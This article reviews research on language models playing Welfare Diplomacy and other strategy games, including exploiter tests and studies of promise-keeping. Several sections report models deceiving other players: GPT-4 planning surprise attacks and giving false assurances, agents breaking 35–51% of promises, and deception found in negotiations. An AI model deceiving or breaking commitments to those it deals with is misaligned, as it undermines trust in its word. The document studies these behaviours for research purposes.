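They tested six models. Five were chat models, trained to follow instructions: OpenAI's GPT-4 (version GPT-4-0613) and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and the faster Claude Instant 1.2, and Meta's Llama 2. The sixth, GPT-4-base, was GPT-4 without that training. Games normally lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn, and each model played five games. The prompts for one game usually totaled more than three million tokens (words or parts of words), so running more games was too expensive.

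In each round, the model wrote its private reasoning, orders and messages. The instructions limited the reasoning to under 500 words and suggested considering relations with the other powers, predicting their orders and deciding how much to attack or defend. They also included the line "Do not romanticize things, be realistic." For the messages, they called for specific deals, such as an agreement to demilitarise a province, and warned against "useless platitudes". After each turn, a model condensed the messages a player had seen into a summary of under 150 words, which replaced the messages in later turns.

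Players could no longer see orders after three turns, so they would usually know about an older attack or broken promise only if a summary had recorded it. The models did not always follow the advice about platitudes. In the published Fall 1903 turn, the Italian and Turkish players sent everyone the same message about their "shared commitment to peace", word for word except for Turkey's signature.

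### Root Nash welfare and its upper bound

Mukobi and colleagues scored each game by its *root Nash welfare*. They divided each player's total Welfare Points by the number of years played, multiplied the seven results together and took the seventh root:

*W* = (*u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*₇)^(1/7).

Root Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the players' yearly points. It equals the ordinary average if everyone scores the same and falls below it if scores are unequal. If the seven powers share 34 points a year, with 16 going to one power and three to each of the others, the average is 4.86 but root Nash welfare is 3.81. Root Nash welfare is zero if any power gets no points.

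To find the highest possible score, Mukobi and colleagues wrote a fixed set of moves that involves no language model. The players peacefully occupy all twelve unowned centres in the first year and disband every unit that winter. Six powers then hold five centres each and Italy holds four, and every centre earns a point a year for the rest of the game. This gives

*W* = (5⁶ × 4)^(1/7) = 62,500^(1/7) ≈ 4.84.

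In a game this long, players can disarm more cautiously without losing much. If they took the same centres but each disbanded only one unit per winter until none were left, root Nash welfare would still be 4.50.

### How the models scored

GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. Mukobi and colleagues plotted the scores in a bar chart without printing the values, so the ranking is more certain than the size of the gaps. All six models ended with fewer centres than the fixed moves would have given them, and that shortfall alone would have kept their scores below the upper bound.

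They also compared the models with players who chose a possible action at random each turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat random play, but many of the agents scored about the same as random play or worse. Random players presumably collect points because they disband some units by chance and seldom manage a supported attack. The paper's introduction describes most of the agents as achieving high welfare, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

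Some of the low scores may reflect incompetence. Mukobi and colleagues measured *basic proficiency* as the average of three percentages: replies the program could read, orders that were legal, and centres on the board that had an owner. In an appendix they describe all the models' proficiency as high, but in the main text they mention the weaker models' lack of it. The measure is also lenient, since seven players who wrote only readable, legal orders but never left their home centres would own 22 of the 34 centres and score 88%.

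GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 reduced their forces steadily over the game, while Llama 2 captured no new centres and seemed to alternate between disbanding many units and building them again. Among models from the same company, the more capable one tended to score higher. Mukobi and colleagues suspected that larger models are better at cooperating but did not try to demonstrate it.

### Messages and prompt wording

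Players scored much lower when they could not send messages, and their scores tended to rise with more rounds of messages per turn. Basic proficiency barely changed, so the lower scores were not simply due to the models playing less competently. Mukobi and colleagues took this as a sign that communication helps players cooperate. But each extra round also gave the models another chance to reason privately and revise their orders, which could have raised the scores by itself.

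A newer experiment partly answers this doubt. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, had seven copies of Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, play four-year games of Welfare Diplomacy with five rounds of messages per turn. The players exchanged real messages in some games, no messages in others, and only greetings containing a random number in the rest. Nash welfare was highest with real messages. Receiving just any message is therefore not enough to match that result, although composing a real one may also help a model plan its own moves.

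To test how much the prompt's wording mattered, Mukobi and colleagues removed or changed eleven elements, one at a time. Two changes bear on why a model disarms. One removed the advice that a power with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband units. The other renamed the game "Oppression Diplomacy" and its points "Oppression Points", which supposedly measured how much a power had invested in "oppressing and controlling its citizens". The scoring stayed the same, so a player who cared only about points should have disarmed just as readily.

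To save money, they ran the full set of changes only on Claude Instant 1.2, the lowest-scoring model. Some changes raised its score, perhaps because a shorter prompt was easier to follow, but it still scored below random play. They also tried some of the changes on Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, and welfare either stayed the same or fell, but they do not specify which changes lowered it. GPT-4 may therefore have disarmed because of the points, the advice or the agreeable name.

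### GPT-4 in the two games

Copies of GPT-4 took centres from one another at a much higher rate in Standard Diplomacy than in Welfare Diplomacy. Mukobi and colleagues repeated the comparison with games of several lengths and found that GPT-4 was about equally proficient under both sets of rules. They also read a few games closely, and their examples show why the rates differed.

In the welfare games, the players claimed unowned centres and soon began to disband units. They gave way easily when they wanted the same centre. In Spring 1901, Austria announced a plan to take Serbia and Bulgaria, but dropped its claim to Bulgaria when Turkey replied that it had intended to take it. Some players were slower to disarm than others. In the first Winter, France disbanded the fleet in Brest, while Russia kept all its units because it considered itself surrounded. But in each of the five games that Mukobi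 and colleagues examined, every player eventually began disbanding units and none rearmed.

These players made peace with everyone. They did not propose alliances against a third power in their messages, and they did not consider attacking anyone in their private reasoning, even after most of the others had disarmed. They also made no detailed plans for responding if someone rearmed, whereas the early-disarmament equilibrium on the toy board depends on such plans. Mukobi and colleagues tested the consequences by adding a defector.

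In the standard games, by contrast, the players typically sorted their neighbours into threats and possible allies on the first turn. In one example, England received separate alliance offers from France and Germany, and wrote in its private reasoning that it would "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a possible surprise attack. In another, Germany and England had allied against France by Fall 1902, and a German army attacked Brest with support from an English fleet in the Mid-Atlantic.

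GPT-4 was not very good at keeping its attacks secret. Before attacking Brest, the German player told the French player exactly where the army was going and described the move as defensive. GPT-4 often did this in the standard games, announcing that its units would enter another player's centre and claiming this was for its own security. A human player who warned a victim like this would usually lose the advantage of surprise.

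GPT-4 also gave false assurances. In Spring 1903, Russia asked Austria to make Galicia, a province on their border, a demilitarised zone. Playing Austria, GPT-4 agreed and said its army there would move to Ukraine for defence. But it also ordered a second army from Vienna into Galicia. Mukobi and colleagues call this a clear case of lying. But the published example does not include Austria's private reasoning for that turn, so the mismatch between GPT-4's message and its orders may instead have been a mistake.

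Despite these attacks, GPT-4 fought far less in the standard games than human players typically do. This could be because it learned to be peaceful in training or because it lacked skill. The prompt may also have contributed, since both versions included advice to make deals about demilitarising provinces.

### Testing the causal claim

Mukobi and colleagues concluded that Welfare Diplomacy encourages more cooperation than the standard game. However, the published prompt code shows that GPT-4 received much less guidance in the standard game, so the rules were not the only difference between the two groups of players.

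| Part of the prompt | Welfare Diplomacy | Standard Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Maximise own Welfare Points | None stated |
| Rules of the variant | Explained | None given, and no mention of 18 centres |
| Advice on disarming | Keep some military power, but consider disbanding if alliances are strong | None |
| Scoreboard | Centres, units and Welfare Points | Centres and units |
| Years remaining | Stated | Stated |
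| Advice on messages | Make specific deals, such as demilitarising a province | The same |

In the standard games, GPT-4 had to rely on what it had learned about Diplomacy in training. It presumably knew that 18 centres win the game, and it may have learned of the game's reputation for betrayal. The prompt gave the number of years left but did not explain who would do well if nobody had won by the end. The welfare prompt described the objective at length and called the variant "very unlike typical games". The two conditions therefore differed in their instructions as well as their rules, and some of the difference in results may come from the instructions.

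Disarmament also lowers the number of captures, because a player with no units cannot take a centre. Fewer captures can still be evidence that welfare rules reduce fighting, since disarmament is one way they could do so. But fewer captures do not by themselves show that GPT-4 became more reluctant to attack, which would require comparing captures with the opportunities for them. Disarmament reduces the number of possible attackers, but it also leaves centres empty and easy to take. GPT-4's copies hardly ever tried to take them in the welfare games, which suggests that a shortage of units was not the only reason for the peace.

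Captured centres are also an imperfect measure of betrayal. A capture counts the same whether the attacker broke a promise or had been openly at war with the victim for years. A centre given away in a trade would also count, although Mukobi and colleagues saw no sign of willing transfers. Betrayals that don't lead to the capture of a centre are left out. Austria's false promise about Galicia would not have counted even if both moves had succeeded, because neither Galicia nor Ukraine contains a supply centre.

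As a second measure, the researchers counted how often several units tried to enter the same province. This count can include a player's own units getting in each other's way, but after looking at individual games, they judged that such accidents were not the majority for the most proficient models. Neither measure records when an alliance began, how long it lasted or who ended it, so the finding that GPT-4 fought less under the welfare rules and prompt is only indirect evidence about alliance stability.

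Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by explaining both games equally fully, using neutral names, giving no advice about disarming, and letting players in both games disband units freely. They could then test the instructions separately, for instance by keeping the welfare rules and adding or removing the advice. To control for the difference in military strength, they could start games under both rules from the same mid-game position, with the same units, centres and agreements.

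Researchers could also keep every rule of Welfare Diplomacy and change one sentence of the instructions, so that players tried to score more points than anyone else instead of as many as they could. If alliances then broke down more often, the new objective would be the likely cause. Researchers would need to list the players' promises, note which ones a player could have gained by breaking, and check those against the orders.

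Some simpler games allow this kind of control. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao et al., 2024) uses a negotiation game whose objective researchers can make fully cooperative, strictly competitive or anything in between. But Liao et al. trained the models further for each objective, so the experiment did not test how one unchanged model responds to different instructions.

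### Later uses of Welfare Diplomacy

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of the two sets of rules with models from 2025 or 2026. Two later projects used the software or the game for other purposes.

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes Diplomacy among its six strategy games, using an environment it credits to Mukobi and colleagues. It uses the game to assess strategic planning, social reasoning and teamwork. Its description of Diplomacy emphasises territorial expansion, alliances and betrayal, which sounds more like the standard rules than the welfare ones. The paper lists the map and the player's role as what researchers can vary in Diplomacy, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of a scoring rule on cooperation.

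Mohammed and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it used the same welfare objective and advice as the 2023 prompts. They mainly studied machine translation, so in many games four powers wrote in English and the other three in German, French or Arabic, with a translation model between them. Their results show that a 2026 model can use messages to raise welfare among its own copies. But because they ran no games under standard rules and included no defector, the results cannot show whether the scoring rule caused the cooperation or whether the cooperation would survive an attack.

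One of their published turns contains a more detailed agreement than GPT-4 usually made. In the first year, the Austrian and Turkish players divided the Balkans, giving Serbia and Rumania to Austria, and Bulgaria and Greece to Turkey. That winter they agreed to freeze the border, stay at three units each and disband more later. By then, the seven powers owned 32 of the 34 centres. This single example, from a game due to end three years later, does not establish that newer models generally make better agreements.

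The translation errors offer a rough test of how much the players depended on particular messages. In 46 cases, a translation model turned "disarmament" into "armament". Games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes between units (correlation 0.34), but the errors had almost no correlation with Nash welfare (−0.03). Mohammed and colleagues caution that such correlations do not establish causation, and 46 errors across 75 games is a small number. The players may have recovered from a misleading message because they had several more rounds to correct it, or because they were inclined to disarm regardless of what it said.

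## What happens when one player defects

In the Welfare Diplomacy games, copies of GPT-4 kept the peace but did not plan how to defend it. Mukobi and colleagues tested how well it held by replacing one or two of the seven players with an *exploiter*, a program that cooperates until the others have cut their forces and then attacks them.

### How the exploiter works

The exploiter goes through three stages.

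1. It plays as the GPT-4 agent, so it negotiates, claims unowned centres and starts to disband units.
2. When the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or when three years have passed, whichever comes sooner, it switches to a program that tries to conquer the board.
3. When an exploiter has captured more than ten centres, or when two years remain, it goes back to playing as the GPT-4 agent, which disbands units and collects points.

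The attack can come early. In the Fall 1903 position, Germany has two of the 12 units on the board, which leaves ten for the other six powers. Those six already had ten in Winter 1902, so a German exploiter would have started its conquest in Spring 1903. A Turkish exploiter, with one unit, would have faced eleven and waited until 1904. The other players would have had no warning in either case, because the exploiter behaves just like a peaceful GPT-4 agent until it attacks.

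*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes the conquest program, FPPI-2. It plays Standard Diplomacy without negotiation and was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. It started by imitating human games, then repeatedly sampled possible orders, estimated how well each would do against earlier versions of itself, and learned to choose the best. When one copy played against six copies of an older program that only imitated humans, it scored 20.4% on average, compared with the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equally strong. One copy of the older program scored 1.4% against six copies of FPPI-2.

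FPPI-2 does not take Welfare Points into account, so the exploiter probably gives up many points while it builds units and fights. It can recover them in the third stage. A player with eleven centres and no units collects eleven points each winter, more than twice what each power would get if all seven divided the board evenly and disarmed.

Mukobi and colleagues first tried to make exploiters by prompting language models to attack, but these did much worse than exploiters that used FPPI-2.

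### Measuring the exploiter's gain

Let π be the strategy of the peaceful agents, ε the exploiter's strategy and *C* the set of players who use it. The gain of exploiter *i* is its score when the players in *C* exploit the others, minus its score when everyone is peaceful:

*g*ᵢ(*C*) = *u*ᵢ(ε for *C*, π for the rest) − *u*ᵢ(π for all).

Mukobi and colleagues define the exploitability score as

*E* = max over *C* of [min over *i* in *C* of *g*ᵢ(*C*)].

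Each set of exploiters gets a score equal to the gain of the member that gained least, and *E* is the highest of these scores. With one exploiter, *E* is the largest gain that any tested power made. With two, it is positive only if both members of at least one pair did better by exploiting the others than by keeping the peace.

The researchers tested England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey each as a single exploiter. They also tested five pairs of exploiters, including England with Turkey and France with Russia. They paired powers that do not border each other because they did not expect two exploiters to coordinate their attacks.

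As an example with invented numbers, suppose every player scores 20 points in a peaceful game. An exploiter scores nothing while it fights, then disbands all its units and keeps its centres for the last three winters.

| Exploiters | Final centres | Points | Gain over peace | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Italy | 9 | 27 | 7 | 7 |
| France and Russia | 11 and 9 | 33 and 27 | 13 and 7 | 7 |
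| England and Turkey | 13 and 6 | 39 and 18 | 19 and −2 | −2 |

If these were the only tests, *E* would be 16 for one exploiter and 7 for two. France and Russia together end with 20 centres, eight more than Germany took alone. But each has fewer than Germany, and the formula counts only the less successful of the two. England and Turkey do not raise the score, because Turkey would have done better by keeping the peace.

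In the real experiment, two exploiters also conquered more of the map than one but had a lower exploitability score. FPPI-2 plays for its own side, and the second exploiter added few centres to the pair's total compared with the number it took for itself. The peaceful players lost more of the map to two attackers than to one, so the lower score does not mean that they defended themselves better.

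### Why the score is uncertain

The score is a lower bound on true exploitability because the experiment tried only one kind of deviation, and a better attacker could raise it. FPPI-2 cannot use messages to mislead its victims or recruit allies, and the exploiter changes stage at fixed points even if another moment would be better. Mukobi and colleagues also did not test some pairs of powers. Anthony and colleagues likewise note that their approximate best response gives only a lower bound. Their agents were fairly exploitable, and the strongest attacker they found won 48% of the time.

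The lower bound applies to the exploiter's average gain over many games, but Mukobi and colleagues ran only one game for each set of exploiters and compared the result with the same power's average over five peaceful games. If exploiting gained nothing on average but scores varied from game to game, one of the five exploiters would still probably come out ahead by luck, and the formula would select that one. The published estimate could therefore overstate the selected exploiter's average gain, even though the best possible exploiter would gain at least as much on average as the selected one.

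The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty, as Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge. They calculated the intervals by resampling scores from the peaceful games, which shows how much the baseline might vary. They could not do the same for the games with exploiters because they ran only one game per set of exploiters.

### Results by model

A single exploiter could take advantage of the other players. Mukobi and colleagues describe most of their agents as highly exploitable, but they show individual models' scores only in a chart and do not rank the models in the text.

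Even an exact ranking would be hard to interpret, because the formula subtracts what the same power scored in peaceful games. If an exploiter scored 30 points against each of two models, but the same power averaged 20 points in peaceful games with the first and 5 with the second, the gains would be 10 and 25. The second model would look much more exploitable, although the attacker did equally well against both. A model that cooperates poorly can therefore get a worse exploitability score without being worse at defence.

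Mukobi and colleagues also filled all seven seats with exploiters. Like GPT-4, these agents began by disarming, but they then rearmed and quickly occupied the whole board. Their root Nash welfare was lower than that of seven peaceful GPT-4 agents. Exploiting the others can benefit one player, but the group does worse if everyone tries it.

### Germany attacks its neighbours

Mukobi and colleagues published excerpts from two games in which exploiters did especially well against GPT-4. They chose these games to illustrate what went wrong, so the excerpts do not show how often each mistake occurred.

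In the first game, Germany was the exploiter. By Spring 1905, it had taken one of England's home centres and had just built three new units, while England had none. GPT-4, playing England, nevertheless wrote in its private reasoning that it was "heartening" that all the powers, including Germany, were "upholding non-aggression pacts".

France had only one unit, in Marseilles. GPT-4, playing France, noted that Germany had expanded into England but hoped Germany would remain committed to peace. It then told Germany that it was glad their peaceful coexistence was continuing and that its unit would stay in Marseilles. In a message to everyone, it added that this was its only unit. France had not yet lost a home centre when it sent these messages, but by Winter 1905 Germany had taken one from France as well and could build three more units.

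That winter, GPT-4, playing Austria, wrote that Germany's aggression was worrying but that Germany did "not appear to be a direct threat". It disbanded its only unit, admitting that this was risky. An army in Munich can reach Vienna in two moves, so Germany could have attacked Austria within a year. Disbanding the unit would add at most six points to Austria's score over the remaining winters, including that of 1905, while losing two centres the next year would reduce its score by ten.

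These players' prompts showed Germany's captures and new units. The new units alone should have been a warning, because Germany was giving up points to keep them.

### France and Russia attack together

In the second game, France and Russia were the exploiters. In Fall 1905, French units stood next to Munich, an unoccupied German home centre. GPT-4, playing Germany, recognised that France and Russia were making aggressive moves, but ordered all its units to hold as a signal of peace. It expected its alliances to provide enough support if an attack came. France took Munich that turn, and Germany did not plan its defence with other players in the following turns.

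Russia also drove an Austrian unit out of Budapest. Austria responded by disbanding its fleet in Trieste and urging everyone else to consider disarming too. It told Russia that the move into Budapest was unexpected but that they could still coexist peacefully. By Winter 1906, Russia had captured every Turkish centre, so Turkey could not expect to score any more points. Turkey still counted Russia among its peaceful allies and wrote that it had "maximized my welfare points by disbanding all of my units".

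### Where the defence failed

The players failed in several ways, and a player that avoided one mistake often made another.

England misread Germany's intentions, and Turkey was still optimistic about peace after losing everything to Russia. Austria in the first game and Germany in the second noticed their opponents' aggression, but that was not enough to save them.

Germany also made a tactical mistake by failing to defend Munich, which was clearly in danger. Ordering a nearby unit there would have blocked an unsupported French attack. England's main mistake was instead failing to build units the previous winter. It had lost one home centre but could have built in the other two. The prompt lists the available builds each winter, so England only needed to choose one.

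None of the players in the excerpts organised a joint response. In the first game, GPT-4, playing England, remarked that Russia still had a relatively strong army. Russia borders Germany and could have threatened it from the east. France wrote to Russia that same turn, but only to praise their peaceful cooperation and say its unit would hold. The peace therefore lacked the collective punishment that made early disarmament an equilibrium on the toy board.

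### Why GPT-4 did not fight back

Mukobi and colleagues call the agents "extremely dovish and credulous" and conclude that they could not punish defectors. Their experiment does not distinguish between several possible explanations for this behaviour.

One possible explanation is that training had made GPT-4 too agreeable. OpenAI trained it partly on people's ratings of its answers, which can lead a model to go along with others even when it should not. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes this as a possible reason why language models concede too early in negotiations. There is evidence of this style in GPT-4o, a related model. In the bargaining experiments of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o could earn as much as people did, but they tended to make concessions to get their proposals accepted.

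Older models were also slow to retaliate in games that require no military tactics. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both from model families in the Welfare Diplomacy study, cooperated more than people do when Fontana and colleagues had them play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Both were especially forgiving when the opponent defected only occasionally. This makes a general tendency towards forgiveness more plausible, although tolerating an occasional defection harms a player much less than ignoring an invasion.

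GPT-4 planned attacks and gave false assurances in the standard games, so agreeableness cannot be the whole explanation. If training did make it peaceful, the effect must have depended on the setting. Researchers could test whether training has this effect by pitting the same exploiter against a model before and after it learns from human ratings. Mukobi and colleagues had such a pair, GPT-4-base and GPT-4, but do not discuss which was easier to exploit. The comparison would also need to account for the base model being less trained to follow instructions.

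Weak tactical skill probably contributed. It would explain why Germany left Munich open, and perhaps why the language models that Mukobi and colleagues told to exploit others did so badly, though those models may also have been reluctant to attack. Researchers could measure the effect of weak tactics by letting a stronger program choose the defenders' orders after an attack while GPT-4 continued to negotiate and decide how many units to keep. If the defenders still lost because GPT-4 had disbanded their units, tactics would not be the main problem.

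The prompt is another possible cause. It described Welfare Points as an investment in the welfare of citizens, and GPT-4 repeated this language while it was under attack, as when Austria disbanded its fleet to "prioritize citizen welfare". But the prompt also included advice to keep some military power. Mukobi and colleagues tested changes to the prompt, but they measured welfare, proficiency and conflicts in self-play, not how much an exploiter could gain, so their results don't show whether the prompt was the cause.

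A better test would keep the exploiter and change only the wording. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) does this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, keeping the payoffs the same while varying the framing of the instructions, the model's persona and the format of its memory. In one version, the model plays against four fixed strategies, including one that copies the opponent's previous move. A similar experiment in Welfare Diplomacy could compare the exploiter's gains under the original prompt and a neutral one.

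GPT-4 may also have failed because it had no practice against defectors in the welfare variant, though it had presumably read about betrayal in Diplomacy. The exploiter behaved peacefully for at most three years before attacking. Researchers could test this explanation by giving GPT-4 a summary of an earlier game in which an exploiter won, or by training it against exploiters, and seeing whether it kept more units or responded sooner.

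Training of this kind can work in simpler settings. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on two-player social dilemmas. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained model cooperated almost fully with copies of itself and with a player that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on bargaining, and the model held up against hostile opponents when general-purpose reasoning models often did not. These results show that training can make a model harder to exploit, but not that GPT-4 failed because it lacked such training. The same training might also overcome other possible causes, such as agreeableness or poor strategy.

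### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the exploiter test in Welfare Diplomacy with models from 2025 or 2026. Experiments in other games suggest that newer models respond much better to a single opponent who defects.

The clearest evidence comes from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), in which models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol play customers and suppliers who make contracts and then decide whether to honour them. When the other side defected, the models defected in return in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. In at most 22.2% of the relevant games, they kept complying while the other side exploited them.

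The same models often broke contracts with cooperative partners. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made more profit than a cooperative reference agent, but did so by defecting against a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of customer defections as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of supplier defections. Models like these might resist an exploiter better than GPT-4 did, but they might also defect first.

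The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* likewise reports that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once. But in a group contribution game from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), cooperation without communication or a manager ranged from 100% for Claude to 0% for Qwen. This range makes it risky to treat GPT-4's passivity as typical of language models.

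Cooperation can resume after retaliation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a repeated game in which two players each choose a quantity and earn more together if both keep their quantities low. When the researchers made the opponent raise its quantity to 5.625 in round 6, the agent raised its own to 5. After the opponent cut its quantity to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75. GPT-4's players in the two exploiter games showed no comparable response to an attack. However, a single demonstration in a two-player game is limited evidence of how newer models would handle an invasion.

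Recognising a threat and acting on it remain separate skills in newer models. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that negotiating agents could accurately infer the other side's preferences but did not reliably use this information to get better deals. Similarly, Austria recognised Germany's aggression in the first game and disarmed anyway. The study concerns preferences in bargaining, though, and an agent that fails to use such information might still respond to an open attack.

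Punishing a defector may be harder in groups. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had agents play a ten-round contribution game in groups of four and let them pay to punish one another. When people have this option, their contributions in the final round rise by about twelve tokens. The agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size. The agents tended to punish the most conspicuous contributor, and whether an agent was punished in one round was almost unrelated to whether it punished others in the next.

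This result is consistent with the frequent retaliation in the contract games. With two parties, a model knows who cheated and can withhold its side of the deal in response. In a group, it has to choose the right target and accept a loss to carry out a punishment that also benefits others. In Welfare Diplomacy, it also has to agree on a plan with other players and move units at the right time. Researchers could test whether newer models can do this by starting a game from the Spring 1905 position, with England disarmed and Germany's new units in place, and checking whether the model playing France asks Russia for help.

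## Observing newer models in games that only one player can win

Researchers and developers have watched models from 2025 and early 2026 play three games that only one player can win: a conquest game inspired by *Risk*, standard Diplomacy, and *So Long Sucker*, which four game theorists invented in 1950.

### The objective in Diplomacy

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose language models play Diplomacy with full negotiation. Unlike GPT-4 in the standard games of 2023, these models received a stated objective. The prompts, which appear in an earlier version of the paper (2025), gave each power the goal of "world domination by controlling 18 supply centers" and advised it to expand aggressively and avoid leaving units in place. The instructions for writing orders repeated the goal of 18 centres and added, "Nothing else will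 do."

*Age of LLM* (2026) tested models in a two-player war game whose prompt urged them to pursue victory. A model that takes this instruction literally has no reason to accept a draw. Peace ended the match in a draw, and the players accepted it only once in 54 matches.

Duffy and colleagues wanted their baseline prompts to contain little instruction, to avoid biasing the models. But advice to expand aggressively goes beyond the rules and may have made the players more hostile than the win condition alone would have.

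The researchers stopped each game after 1925 and scored the player they were testing by adding three numbers:

Game Score = years survived + centres held + years left at the time of a solo victory.

The last number is zero for a player who does not win. If 1901 counts as year 1, a player who reaches the end of 1925 with ten centres scores 25 + 10 = 35, and one eliminated in 1910 scores 10. A player who wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53, because winners get credit for all 25 years.

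The total number of points can vary under this formula, whereas draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring divide a fixed total. If all seven powers survived and together owned all 34 centres, they would score 209 points, and each early elimination would lower that total. Winning in 1925 would be worth only one point more than finishing with 17 centres. A player that cared about this score would therefore value its survival highly and gain little from betraying an ally at the end. But the published prompts mention only the 18 centres needed to win, so the score measured the models' results without giving them a reason to make peace.

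Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an online Diplomacy league for language-model agents, scores unfinished games in proportion to the centres each player holds, so a player who gives centres to an ally at the end loses as many points as the ally gains.

### Prompts that urged the models to attack

Many models ordered their units to hold, which wins no territory, so Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive sets of instructions. In the mildest, they told players to support their own attacks before those of their allies. In the next, they called nearly every hold a wasted turn, and in the last they told players that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, ordered holds 58.9% of the time with the original instructions, and 45.8%, 40.8% and 24.1% of the time with the three new sets. With the most aggressive prompt, another small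 model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France instead of three and captured almost twice as many centres.

Larger models can respond to such prompts too. *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, Duffy's article in Every, reports that an aggressive prompt turned GPT-5 from an easy victim into a strong player.

These results are better evidence about aggression than about loyalty. A unit that stops holding may attack an ally, attack an enemy, or occupy an empty province. The last prompt also added examples of support orders, which could have improved play without making the models more hostile. Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded more often under this prompt, but Duffy and colleagues do not report how many of those orders helped another power. They also do not compare promise-keeping across the prompts, so their experiment does not show whether prompting a model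 more strongly to win makes it break more promises.

Players became less friendly as they gained ground. After each round of negotiation, the models rated the other powers on a scale from enemy to ally. All except Claude Opus 4 gave lower ratings the more centres they held, while the other powers' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral. This fits the win condition, since a player approaching 18 centres needs less help and has to take the remaining centres from somebody. The lower ratings could also reflect how the player grew, because a power with many centres has usually made enemies by taking them.

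### Which promises the players broke

Duffy and colleagues measured reliability by tracking the promises that four models made as France, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another compared them with the player's next orders. The models broke between 35.2% and 51.2% of their promises on average, and the rate depended heavily on what they had promised.

| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of the four models |
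|---|---|
| Stay out of a conflict | 10.4% to 29.9% |
| Not attack, or protect | 18.9% to 49.3% |
| Join an attack | 59.8% to 78.1% |
| Support another player's unit | 65.8% to 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic cost of each promise and broke those that would have limited them most. The difficulty of keeping each promise may also explain much of this pattern. A player can stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but supporting an ally requires the right order at the right time. The prompt made this harder because it listed the orders for supporting a player's own units but left the player to work out those for supporting other powers. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these "betrayals" may have been mistakes. The judging was also uncertain, as three GPT-4o judges with different settings agreed 84% of the time in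 a check of 50 messages.

The method also misses slower betrayals because the judge compared each promise only with the next orders. In one published game, Kimi K2, playing France, told Italy in Fall 1906 to withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, France would move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied. In Spring 1908, France sent the army in Tuscany to invade Rome, noting in its private diary that this would prepare for further expansion. Because the attack came three turns after the deal, it would not count as a broken promise.

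To learn how long alliances last, researchers would have to follow each one until it ended. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) did something close to this for people playing Diplomacy online. A friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that had lasted ten or more. Alliances can therefore become steadier even in a game with only one winner, either because trust grows with time or because the less reliable pairs have already split up. Softmax collects data that could support a similar study of language models. Players can attach pledges to their messages, such as a promise to keep out of a province, and the program records each one they break.

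### A race to finish first

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, designed a simpler game in which players need less tactical skill and have more reason to talk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Ten form four regions, one in each corner of the map, and the other two control movement across the middle. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions. The first to do so wins, and the other three lose.

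Some objectives conflict more than others. There are only two diagonal pairs of regions, so at least two of the four players must want the same pair. Players who want different pairs can help each other for most of the game, but each must stop the other from finishing first. Players also have to find out who wants what, because objectives are secret and each player sees only the territories they own or border.

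On each turn, a player may open one private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can agree not to attack each other, to share information or to attack a third player together. They can also place up to two armies a turn on someone else's territory, which is a sacrifice because the armies then belong to the other player. Agreements are not binding, and models read in the prompt that deals "are flexible and may change over time".

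O'Neill and colleagues ran 1,136 games, 82 of them with one human player and three models. They used six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and measured typical behaviour by assigning models to seats at random. In the 82 games that matched the human players' starting positions, the models reached a deal in 94.0% of their negotiations and accepted 67.6% of the deals without a counteroffer. They kept 70.2% of their agreements, while people kept 65.4%, but the difference was not statistically clear. A GPT-5.2 judge that read the models' private reasoning found deception in 20.2% of their negotiations.

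The models seldom attacked the players they were negotiating with. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with a separation score,

*S* = 1 − Σ min(*a*ⱼ, *n*ⱼ) / Σ max(*a*ⱼ, *n*ⱼ),

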